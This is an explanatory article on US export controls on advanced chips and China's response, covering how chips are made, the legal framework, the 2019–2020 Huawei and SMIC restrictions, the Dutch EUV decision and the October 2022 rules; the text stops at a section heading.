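# US export controls on advanced chips and China's response, including the 7nm chip of 2023

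## How are advanced chips made, and what is an export control?

US export controls on advanced chips bar companies from sending certain chips, chipmaking machines, software and know-how to China without a US government license. The Commerce Department restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications networks, in May 2019, and to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which runs China's most advanced processor factories, in December 2020. In October 2022 it extended the restrictions to China as a whole, covering the chips that AI developers use and the machines that make them. The latest addition, in November 2026, covers computing power that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad.

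The Chinese government has put more than $100 billion into building its own chip industry. On August 29, 2023, Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a phone whose processor SMIC had made at the 7nm node, or generation of chipmaking technology. The US government had explicitly tried to keep both companies from making anything more advanced than 10nm, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. People have argued ever since about what the controls can achieve. To follow that argument, it helps to know how a factory makes a chip and how American law can reach a factory in Taiwan.

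### From design software to finished chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds billions of tiny switches, called transistors, and the wiring between them. No single company makes an advanced chip from start to finish. Nvidia, the American firm behind the best-known AI chips, designs chips but owns no chip factory. It pays a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to make them.

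Engineers design a chip by describing in code what it should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) programs turn that description into a layout of transistors and wires, then check that the layout will work and that a factory can build it. Engineers need these programs because a chip can have billions of transistors, too many to place by hand. CSIS found that, as of 2023, every company with mature EDA software for 7nm chips was American. The largest are Synopsys and Cadence.

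The finished layout goes to the foundry, most often Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC earned 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those shares include revenue from many older, simpler chips, and TSMC's lead is even wider for the most advanced ones.

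Inside the factory, machines build up the chips layer by layer on a wafer, a disk of silicon 300mm across. For each layer:

1. A deposition machine lays a thin film of material over the wafer, in places only a few atoms thick.
2. Another machine coats the film with a chemical that reacts to light, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it.
3. A developing liquid washes away part of the coating and leaves the rest as a stencil.
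4. An etching machine, usually working with electrically charged gas, removes the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare.
5. Inspection machines measure the result and look for flaws, because a mistake in one layer can ruin everything above it.

Then the cycle starts again. An advanced wafer goes through many hundreds of steps and spends months in the factory.

Lithography, more than any other step, determines how fine the pattern can be. Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5nm, which air and glass absorb, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. It is also the largest equipment maker overall, with $27.5 billion of a $136.2 billion market in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment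 Suppliers in 2025*. A factory without EUV can still print very fine patterns with DUV machines by building each pattern through several rounds of exposure, deposition and etching. This is called multi-patterning, and every extra round takes time and adds a chance of error.

Besides lithography machines like ASML's, a foundry needs equipment for deposition, etching and inspection. According to DQIndia's *Who really controls chip supply*, Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan lead in deposition and etching, and KLA, also American, leads in inspection. China has its own equipment makers, including Naura and AMEC, but in 2023 industry experts told CSIS that all the Chinese firms together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment that a 7nm foundry requires.

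The last stage is packaging, in which a plant cuts the wafer into separate chips, mounts the good ones on a base that connects them to the rest of the device, and tests them. This stage has become difficult for AI chips because the plant must also join the processor to several stacks of memory with thousands of very fine connections.

### What a node name means

Decades ago a node's name roughly matched a real dimension on the chip, such as the length of part of a transistor, but now it is just a label. On TSMC's 7nm process, for example, the most tightly packed wires repeat about every 40nm. Companies also choose their names independently, so the names can't be compared directly across companies. Intel's 10nm process had about the same transistor density as TSMC's 7nm, and in 2021 Intel renamed a version of it "Intel 7." SMIC called the process used for the Huawei phone's chip N+2, but outside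 engineers class it as 7nm because its features are close in size to those of other companies' 7nm chips.

Within one company's range, a smaller number means a later process that fits more transistors into the same area and usually uses less energy for each operation. A node name is therefore a fair guide to how advanced a manufacturer is, although it is not a measurement.

By that guide, 7nm was already old when the Mate60 Pro appeared. TSMC was mass-producing 7nm chips with DUV machines by 2018. It has since moved through 5nm and 3nm to 2nm, which first brought in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, 7nm supplied 10% of TSMC's wafer revenue, 5nm 28%, 3nm 33% and 2nm 8%, according to *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026).

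### How a phone processor differs from an AI chip

TSMC makes processors for Apple's phones and AI chips for Nvidia, sometimes on closely related processes, but the chips differ greatly in size. A phone processor covers roughly 100 square millimeters, about the area of a fingernail. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, covers 814 square millimeters, close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. A wafer has room for more than 600 of the phone processors but only about 60 H100s.

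The large chip is also more likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that flaws land on the wafer at random, with an average of one for every ten square centimeters. The probability that a chip of *A* square centimeters has no flaws is then *e* to the power of −0.1*A*, or about 90% for the phone processor and 44% for a chip the size of the H100. Designers reduce the effect by including spare blocks, so that a chip with a flaw in one block can still be sold with that block turned off. But yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, still falls quickly with size, so a factory that produces phone processors at an acceptable cost may not be able to do the same with AI chips.

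AI chips also differ from phone processors in the memory they need. A phone processor uses ordinary low-power memory that delivers tens of gigabytes per second. An AI chip does so many calculations at once that such memory would leave it idle most of the time. It needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. The H100's HBM delivers more than three terabytes per second. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that some experts regard HBM as a key chokepoint for China's AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series.

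At several steps, a chipmaker depends on one to three suppliers, nearly all of them in the United States or in places that work closely with it. A factory that loses one of these suppliers may not be able to find another. Every 7nm factory in the world also uses American technology, according to CSIS, so Washington can set terms even for sales between two foreign companies.

### The law behind the controls

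The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on August 13, 2018 as part of that year's defense bill. The previous statute dated from 1979, and its last extension ran out in August 2001. From then until 2018, presidents kept the licensing system going by declaring a national emergency and using their emergency economic powers (Congressional Research Service, 2018).

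The Act covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military or similar uses. The State Department controls weapons under a separate system. The Act's definition of an export, given in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Export Control Reform* (2019), includes shipping a machine abroad, sending a file abroad, and revealing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The Act also covers "reexports" from one foreign country to another. Congress cautioned that controls the United States imposes alone on items widely available elsewhere are generally less effective. The Dutch government's agreement is therefore important for controlling a machine that only a Dutch company makes.

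The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. They apply only to items "subject to" them, and BIS's *Part 734* defines which items those are. They include everything inside the United States and every American-made item anywhere in the world. They also include foreign products that contain enough controlled American content. For China the usual threshold is 25% of the product's value, but BIS has set it at zero for some chipmaking machines, so a single American chip inside is enough. The regulations don't cover published information or ordinary fundamental research.

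An item can be subject to the regulations and still need no license. BIS assigns a code to each type of controlled item on its Commerce Control List. The code for the most powerful chips is 3A090, which BIS created in October 2022. Whether a seller needs a license depends on why BIS controls the item and where it is going, so the same product may need a license for some countries but not others. BIS can also notify a single company that it must apply for a license, without first changing the rules for everyone.

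The license review policy determines how BIS treats an application. Under a "presumption of denial," BIS will refuse unless there is a special reason to approve. Under "case-by-case" review, it weighs each application on its merits. This difference can matter more than the license requirement. Nvidia's H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, needed a license for China both before and after January 15, 2026, but on that day BIS moved it from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions that include testing in the United States. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) reports that some lawyers describe the older policy as "effectively barring" exports.

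Other controls depend on the buyer. The Entity List names organizations that the government reasonably believes are acting against US national security or foreign policy, or that pose a significant risk of doing so. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, generally decides who goes on it. Each entry has its own license requirement and review policy, and the requirement can cover goods that anyone else in the same country could buy without a license. In July 2025 Cadence, the EDA company, pleaded guilty to violations and paid about $213 million over sales of design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had listed in 2015.

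A list of names has a weakness because a listed company can own or set up others that are not on it. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that would automatically cover any firm at least half owned by listed entities. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until January 10, 2027.

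An end-use control can apply to any item, depending on what the buyer will do with it. BIS has long used such controls against nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programs. They suit chipmaking because the same machines serve old and new nodes. Industry sources told CSIS that a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its equipment when moving between 14nm and 10nm production. Since October 2022 an exporter has needed a license for many items if it knows they will help make advanced chips in China. "Knowledge" includes awareness that this is highly probable, and BIS may infer it from a company's willful avoidance of the facts, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory summary for staff. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power works the same way. It applies to advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters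 in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The export control with the longest reach is the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods that companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. A version of it has existed since 1959. For example, a foundry in Taiwan might make a processor that Huawei designed. The chip contains no American parts and never passes through the United States, but the foundry etches its wafers with a Lam Research machine based on American technology. Under the rule, equipment essential to production counts as a "major component" of the plant, and whatever the plant makes with it can fall under US law. This applies even if the machine was built outside the United States, as long as the technology behind it is American. The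 Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* makes clear that testing equipment also counts and that the rule covers both unfinished and finished wafers.

Almost every advanced chip in the world is made with American equipment, but a chip needs a US license only if its destination or customer also falls within the rule. BIS has marked Huawei's entry on the Entity List with a footnote for this purpose, so a Taiwanese foundry that knows Huawei is the buyer needs a license to ship the chip out of Taiwan. It would normally need no license to make a similar chip on the same machine for a phone company in Seoul. BIS has since written other versions of the rule, including one that covers advanced AI chips bound for China, whoever the buyer is. A Taiwanese foundry has strong reasons to comply because it needs American machines, spare parts and servicing to stay in business, and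 BIS can restrict those too.

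## How did the US first restrict Huawei and SMIC?

In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. ZTE relied on American chips, and within a month it had stopped most of its operations. President Trump then intervened for ZTE, and the department lifted the ban in July after the company agreed to pay a $1 billion fine. CSIS describes the ZTE ban and the 2019 Huawei controls as a turning point, after which China made self-sufficiency in chips a top national security priority.

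Huawei was harder to cut off because it designed many of its own chips. BIS restricted it three times between May 2019 and August 2020, and each later rule covered purchases that the previous one had left legal.

### Huawei's listing and the chips outside it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List on May 16, 2019. It based the decision mainly on a 13-count federal indictment (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2019), which accused Huawei of illegally supplying goods and banking services from the United States to Iran and deceiving officials about it. Suppliers then needed a license to send Huawei anything subject to US export regulations, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. The listing included HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, but according to CSIS, the government's security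 concern at that point was mainly Huawei's 5G network equipment rather than its phones or chips.

Many American chips were not subject to the regulations. Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx sold chips made outside the United States, and they could legally keep selling many of these to Huawei. The foreign direct product rule covered relatively few products. *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the rule had until then applied only if the United States controlled both the American technology and the finished foreign product for national security reasons.

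Huawei could also use its own designs. In late 2018, it and Apple were the only companies selling phones with 7nm processors, which both designed themselves and paid TSMC to make. After the listing, HiSilicon could still send designs to TSMC in Taiwan. Its engineers used American software and TSMC used American machines, but the resulting chips were foreign products that the rules didn't cover. Industry sources told CSIS that American chipmakers were losing revenue mainly because Huawei was replacing their chips with its own, not because the listing blocked their sales.

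### The foreign direct product rules of 2020

In May 2020 Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, complained that Huawei had responded to the listing with an "indigenization effort" that was "still dependent on U.S. technologies," as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* records. BIS made use of that dependence. Under its new rule, published in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), two kinds of foreign product came under US law:

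- chip designs that Huawei or a listed affiliate produced with certain American technology or software, such as EDA programs
- chips that a foreign factory made from a Huawei design, if the factory's essential equipment was based on American technology.

TSMC now needed a license to ship HiSilicon's chips to Huawei, so HiSilicon could no longer count on its main manufacturer.

The rule took effect on May 15, but a foundry that had started making a Huawei chip by then could ship it until September 14. The department wanted to spare foreign foundries an immediate loss. The grace period also let Huawei collect those chips.

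The rule on finished chips left a larger gap because it covered only those Huawei had designed. A company such as MediaTek of Taiwan could still sell Huawei a phone processor it had designed for general sale, even though the foundry used the same American machines. CSIS reports that Huawei used this gap to build an enormous stockpile, on top of what it had bought before May.

BIS closed this gap on August 17. The revised rule dropped the condition about Huawei's designs and applied to any foreign-made chip produced with the specified American technology if the seller knew the chip would go into something Huawei made, bought or ordered. It also applied if Huawei was the buyer, a go-between or the end user. The aim was to restrict foreign-made chips to the same degree as comparable American ones, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access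 to U.S. Technology* (2020). BIS also listed 38 more Huawei affiliates in 21 countries, many of them part of its cloud computing business, because it expected Huawei to use them to get around the controls. A temporary license that had allowed some dealings with Huawei since 2019 also ended.

### What happened to Huawei

Huawei's chip stockpile delayed the damage. Its revenue still grew in 2020, to CNY891.4 billion, but fell about 29% in 2021, to CNY636.8 billion (about $100 billion), according to Huawei's *2021 Annual Report*. Revenue fell by half in the consumer business, which includes phones, but by only 7% in the carrier business, which sells network equipment, according to TechNode's *Huawei revenue fell 29%, profit grew in 2021* (2022). That pattern fits a shortage of advanced chips, because phones need far more of them and Huawei saved its stock for network equipment and its most expensive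 phones.

Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019. Early in 2023, it told investors it hoped to sell 30 million that year, a drop of 88%. This somewhat overstates the chip shortage's effect on Huawei's remaining phone business, because the 2019 figure includes Honor, a cheaper phone brand that Huawei sold in late 2020. But Huawei sold Honor largely because it could no longer get enough chips for it. Selling businesses also helps explain why Huawei's net profit rose by 76% in 2021 even as its revenue fell sharply.

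Unlike the 2019 listing, the August rule worked, because Huawei depended on a few foreign foundries that in turn depended on American equipment. A Chinese foundry with enough equipment of its own could offer Huawei an alternative, and SMIC was the obvious candidate.

### The Dutch decision on EUV machines

The US government was already trying to keep the most advanced lithography machines away from SMIC. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a license to sell an EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer. ASML never named the customer, but Nikkei and others reported that it was SMIC.

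American officials looked for a legal way to block the sale, but a Commerce Department audit showed that the machine's American content was below the 25% threshold required, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. The administration then tried to persuade the Dutch government. Defense officials met their Dutch counterparts several times, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House on July 18, officials gave him a classified report on what China might do with the technology. Shortly after the visit, the Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's license, which had expired unused on June 30.

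CSIS dates an informal understanding between the US and Dutch governments to early 2020. The Dutch needed no new law to carry it out. EUV machines were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of countries coordinates export controls on dual-use goods, so ASML needed an export license that the Dutch government could withhold. The decision probably mattered a great deal, since industry sources told CSIS that ASML had been ready to ship and that SMIC planned to develop an EUV process with European research labs.

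The understanding did not cover DUV machines, which the Wassenaar countries had decontrolled in 2014. In March 2021 ASML announced that it had extended a volume purchase agreement with SMIC for DUV machines through the end of that year. In a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2021), Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Michael McCaul, both Republicans, asked the Commerce Department to persuade the Dutch to stop those sales too.

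### "Uniquely required"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List on December 18, 2020, citing evidence of SMIC's dealings with Chinese military companies. It had already told some suppliers in September that certain goods for SMIC needed a license, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist*. The listing extended that requirement to everything subject to US export regulations. BIS would presume denial only for items "uniquely required for production of semiconductors at advanced technology nodes," which it defined as 10nm and below, including EUV technology, and would review everything else case by case. This policy was unusually mild, since BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) applied the presumption of denial to every item for 60 of the 77 organizations and people it covers.

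BIS did not define "uniquely required." Orrick's *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021), a law firm's analysis, illustrates the problem using a car that can go 300 miles per hour. The car needs tires and fuel, but under the regulations' usual definition of "required," only the engine counts, because it is specially responsible for the speed. It counts even if it can also run more slowly. Adding "uniquely" would seem to narrow the term to an engine that can run only at that speed. Orrick also reports that a senior BIS official gave the industry contradictory guidance, saying once that a tool usable both above and below 10nm would escape the presumption of denial, and another time that such a tool was exactly what the phrase meant.

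On the narrow reading, the policy covered very little, because the reuse rate of more than 90% that CSIS reported applies to the move from 14nm to 10nm, which crosses the line BIS had drawn. McCaul and Rubio made the same objection three days after the listing. Their letter, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul and Rubio Call for Strengthening of Entity List Rules for SMIC* (2020), cites TSMC as saying that a chipmaker can reuse nearly 95% of its older tools below 10nm. TSMC's figure, as DV Hardware reported it, compares 10nm with 7nm, which are both on the restricted side of the line. It is therefore weaker evidence for their point than the CSIS figure, though it suggests that a factory able to make 10nm chips would need few new types of machine for 7nm.

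The two lawmakers wanted BIS to move the threshold to 16nm and replace "uniquely required" with "capable of producing." An etching machine that worked at both 28nm and 7nm would then have faced a presumption of denial, and American equipment makers would have lost sales for SMIC's older production lines too. BIS kept its wording. In January 2022 two Republican senators, Hagerty and Cotton (2022), were still asking for the change and complained of news reports that the Commerce Department was blocking it.

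McCaul and Rubio also warned that companies would rearrange their supply chains to stay outside the rules. BIS had just written a foreign direct product rule for Huawei but had not applied a similar one to SMIC. American equipment makers build many of their machines in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and CSIS found that in some cases they didn't need to apply for a license. When they did apply, they could truthfully say that a machine also served older nodes, and BIS often approved the sale. The listing definitely blocked little besides EUV equipment, which the Dutch were already withholding.

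### $103 billion in licenses

In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing data for November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021. The figures below come from *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods*, a Reuters report in Deccan Herald. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021) gives nearly the same figures.

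| | Huawei's suppliers | SMIC's suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses approved | 113 | 188 |
| Value | $61 billion | nearly $42 billion |
| Share of applications approved | 69% | more than 90% |
| Licenses for "non-sensitive" goods | 80 | 121 |

BIS refused fewer than 1% of the SMIC applications, according to McCaul (2024), in *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement*.

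A license permits a sale but doesn't require one, and the Commerce Department said exporters use only about half of their licenses. Licenses generally last four years. SMIC's total revenue in 2021 was about $5.4 billion, so much of the $42 billion probably never turned into shipments. The department called the data an "arbitrary snapshot," and the period covered does begin more than a month before SMIC's listing.

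"Non-sensitive" can also wrongly suggest that all the goods were low-tech. It means only that the seller needed a license because of who the buyer was. According to a report summarized by the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), goods outside the control list are "certainly not uniformly low-tech." The presumption of denial for Huawei, according to the same report, applied only to items capable of supporting 5G, which helps explain how the US could still approve $61 billion in licenses for sales to such a heavily restricted company.

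The license totals show that BIS was applying the December 2020 policy much as its text allowed, but not how many machines SMIC received, or which ones. Buying still wasn't easy for SMIC, because applications often sat in long reviews while officials argued over them (Euronews, 2022). Industry sources told CSIS that after August 2021, BIS typically denied nearly all applications to supply SMIC's most advanced factories, although the written policy had not changed.

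Some equipment reached SMIC without a license. In 2021 and 2022 Applied Materials shipped parts of ion implanters from the United States to its Korean subsidiary, which assembled them and sent them to China. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) values the illegal shipments at about $126 million, and an order from the bureau identifies the customer as SMIC and its listed subsidiaries. The penalty was the maximum the law allowed, but it came more than three years after the last shipment.

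CSIS concluded that under the controls of this period, SMIC could still legally buy every type of machine that a 7nm line requires, with DUV lithography in place of EUV. By July 2022 at the latest, and possibly a year earlier, SMIC was selling simple 7nm chips to a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines.

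## What did the October 2022 rules restrict?

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that extended the restrictions from named companies to all of China. The parts on chipmaking took effect that day, a limit on work by Americans on October 12, and the parts on AI chips and supercomputers on October 21, according to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

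At the start of September 2022, Nvidia and AMD, another American chip designer, disclosed that the Commerce Department now required them to get licenses before selling their most powerful AI chips to China. The October rule replaced those company-specific orders with thresholds that applied to every seller.

### The official reasons

In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said it believed China was using advanced chips for supercomputers and AI. According to the bureau, the Chinese military used supercomputers to help design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and used AI to make faster decisions, plan logistics and run autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming. The bureau said the government also used AI surveillance tools to track its citizens.

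The United States had tried to keep chips from military users before. In 2015 it stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centers, including the National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, the ban ended direct sales, but shell companies kept buying the chips, and the university built new supercomputers with them.

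BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion," which removes barriers between civilian industry and the military, makes it harder to tell what a buyer will do with a product. If sellers can't tell military buyers from civilian ones, the only reliable way to deny chips to the military is to deny them to everyone in China. This is a good argument for a broad rule, but it doesn't show how much the military gained from commercial AI chips, and BIS did not estimate what share of them ended up in military use.

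Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a wider aim three weeks earlier. Under the old "sliding scale" policy, the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced processors and memory chips. He also cited that year's controls on Russia as proof that export controls could harm an adversary as well as prevent sales.

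Thea Kendler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export licensing, wrote that the measures sought to achieve exactly the lead Sullivan had set as a goal (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). This goes further than the military reasons, because a Chinese factory that never sold a chip to the army would still narrow the American lead.

### The AI chip threshold

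Under the new code 3A090, a chip needed a license for China if it met both of these conditions:

- **Computing power:** its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
- **Data rate:** it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips, counting both directions and all its connections, but not its traffic with working memory.

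Chips can work with numbers of different lengths, and many AI chips do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. Multiplying speed by number length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. Later rules call this product total processing performance (TPP). BIS told companies to calculate it using the highest speeds the manufacturer advertises and the number format that gives the largest result.

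Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, shows how this works. The speeds below come from a data sheet by NVIDIA (2021).

| Number format | Trillion operations per second | Bits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 19.5 | 64 | 1,248 |
| 32-bit | 19.5 | 32 | 624 |
| 16-bit | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| 8-bit | 624 | 8 | 4,992 |

The A100's score is therefore 4,992, 4% above the limit. Nvidia also advertises 624 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS excluded these figures from the score. The A100's main link to other chips carries 600 GB/s, the minimum speed at which the rule applies.

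BIS seems to have drawn the line with the A100 in mind. The A100's predecessor, the V100, had a link of only 300 GB/s, according to ALCF (2021), a presentation from an American supercomputing center. The rule therefore did not cover the V100. The same slides show that the A100 is a 7nm chip. A Chinese foundry that mastered 7nm would be working at the same node as a chip the United States now refused to sell.

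The data rate threshold was meant to separate data center chips from others. Developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and the chips must constantly exchange results. A powerful chip for a video game console works mostly alone and doesn't need such a fast link, so CSIS expected Chinese buyers to keep access to chips of that kind. But the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, so a designer could avoid it by reducing a chip's specifications below one of them. Nvidia soon did this with the A800 and H800, which it made for the Chinese market.

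The control also covered computers and circuit boards containing such a chip, along with related software and technology. It applied to Hong Kong but not to Macau, which the Bureau of Industry and Security treats as a separate destination, according to its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022).

### Supercomputers

A chip below the AI threshold could still need a license if the seller knew it was for a supercomputer in China. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. The volume is roughly equal to 6,400 square feet of floor covered with racks 6.5 feet high.

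Kendler described the machines covered by the rule as "exascale supercomputers." An exascale machine performs 1,000 petaflops, but the rule's limit is 100. About 5,100 A100s would reach that limit at their top advertised speed for 64-bit calculations. A company that put that many in one hall to train AI models would have a supercomputer under the rule, even if it never used them for scientific work.

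This control covered many ordinary processors, and it applied to building, running, maintaining and repairing a supercomputer. Sellers could have difficulty knowing whether it applied, because companies don't usually publish the volume of their computer rooms. Kendler advised sellers who knew a system's computing power but not its size to ask BIS.

### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia and AMD pay TSMC to make their AI chips in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only American-made chips would have missed most of the trade. BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule that covers any chip above the AI threshold if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment and knows the chip is going to China. A second new rule of this kind covers foreign-made goods for Chinese supercomputers.

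The AI chip version of the rule also covers exports from China. Suppose a company in Shanghai uses American software to design an AI chip above the threshold, and wants TSMC to make it. The company needs a US license to send the production files out of China. If it sends them without one, TSMC is not allowed to do anything further with them. BIS justified this by pointing to earlier cases in which chips from Chinese designers had ended up supporting the military.

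The restriction on Chinese designs addressed a common criticism of the September orders. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China, according to a Fubon Securities estimate cited by CSIS. Critics said blocking those sales would hand Nvidia's customers to Chinese chip designers, who could use the revenue to catch up. Under the October rule, these designers could no longer have their best chips made abroad. They would have to rely on Chinese foundries, so the success of the chip controls came to depend on how far SMIC could advance.

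BIS dropped the performance threshold for 28 organizations already on the Entity List. A foreign company needed a license to supply them with any product made using the specified American technology, even a simple chip. The 28 included seven national supercomputing centers, the National University of Defense Technology, the server maker Sugon, the processor designer Phytium, and AI companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. BIS wrote that it had listed all of them between 2015 and 2021, but in the rule's entries, one listing dates from 2001 and another from August 2022.

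Several important companies were not among the 28. SMIC was left out, although it was on the Entity List. Cambricon, a capable Chinese designer of AI chips, was not on the Entity List at all. CSIS found this surprising because Cambricon's customers included companies that supplied supercomputers to the military.

A separate rule issued the same day dealt with buyers that American officials couldn't inspect. If the Chinese government held up an inspection for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, a warning list for buyers whose legitimacy it can't confirm. After another 60 days without cooperation, BIS could begin moving the company to the Entity List.

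### Machines and factories

The other half of the rule covered chipmaking. BIS added 11 kinds of deposition equipment to its control list under a new code, 3B090. Most of them lay down the metals that connect transistors to the wiring above, where a tiny gap can ruin a connection. One entry covers machines that can fill a space with tungsten or cobalt and leave no gap wider than 3nm. Exporters needed a license to send any of the 11 kinds to a factory in China, whatever the factory made.

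According to Kendler, only American companies produced these tools. That made them a sensible place to start, since the United States could cut off the supply without another government's help. The new code didn't cover etching machines or DUV lithography machines, which foreign companies also make.

The end-use control reached much further. It covered any item subject to US export regulations, from an etching machine to a spare valve, if the seller knew it would help make chips at a Chinese factory that produced any of the following:

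- **Logic chips**, meaning processors, at 16/14nm or below, or with "non-planar" transistors. These rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat, and most manufacturers adopted them at about 16/14nm.
- **DRAM**, the working memory in computers and phones, at 18nm half-pitch or less. Half-pitch is half the distance at which the chip's tightest pattern of lines repeats.
- **NAND flash**, the memory that stores files, with 128 layers or more.

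Sellers also needed a license to supply chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology to a factory if they didn't know what it made. This control depended only on what the factory made, whereas the "uniquely required" policy for SMIC depended on what else a machine could do. BIS had also moved the threshold to where McCaul and Rubio had wanted it in 2020.

The rule defines a "facility" as a single building, which later proved to be a weakness. If a company makes 14nm and 28nm chips in the same building, the control covers both lines, but it doesn't cover a separate building that makes only 28nm chips, even on the same site.

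BIS would by default deny license applications for Chinese-owned factories, but it would review applications case by case for factories owned by companies from the United States and allied countries. The case-by-case review mattered to South Korean companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix, which make much of their memory in China. BIS also gave some companies individual authorizations to continue operating.

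China could try to build its own chipmaking machines, so the rule also required a license for any item subject to the regulations that would help develop or produce such equipment there. This requirement was broad enough to cover parts for a lithography machine that prints features just under 2,500nm, a level that leading chipmakers passed decades ago. A Chinese toolmaker could lose its American components even if it only supplied factories making old types of chip, although those factories could still buy American machines.

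### Work by Americans

Some foreign machines contain too little American technology to be subject to the regulations, but Americans might still sell, install or repair them. BIS restricted that work under a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that Congress had created to control what "US persons" do to support nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. Until then, these limits had generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to such activities.

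In the October rule, BIS formally notified all US persons that helping to make advanced chips in China could support weapons of mass destruction. They now needed a license to ship items to factories above the thresholds, facilitate such shipments, or service the machines there, even if they did not know what the chips were for. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, some refugees, companies organized under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States.

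The word "facilitating" could have covered almost anyone at an equipment company. On October 28, BIS explained that the restriction applied to people who authorize shipments, deliver items or service machines. It did not apply to staff who only arrange transport or prepare financial documents, unless they knew of a violation. BIS wrote its guidance into the regulations a year later, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*.

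This restriction could hurt a factory that already had all its machines. CSIS points out that equipment makers often keep staff at their customers' factories to give advice, solve problems and make repairs. But the restriction couldn't stop a Dutch or Japanese engineer from doing the same work on a Dutch or Japanese machine. Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to make their own rules for that, which they did in 2023.

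### A whole country and its existing factories

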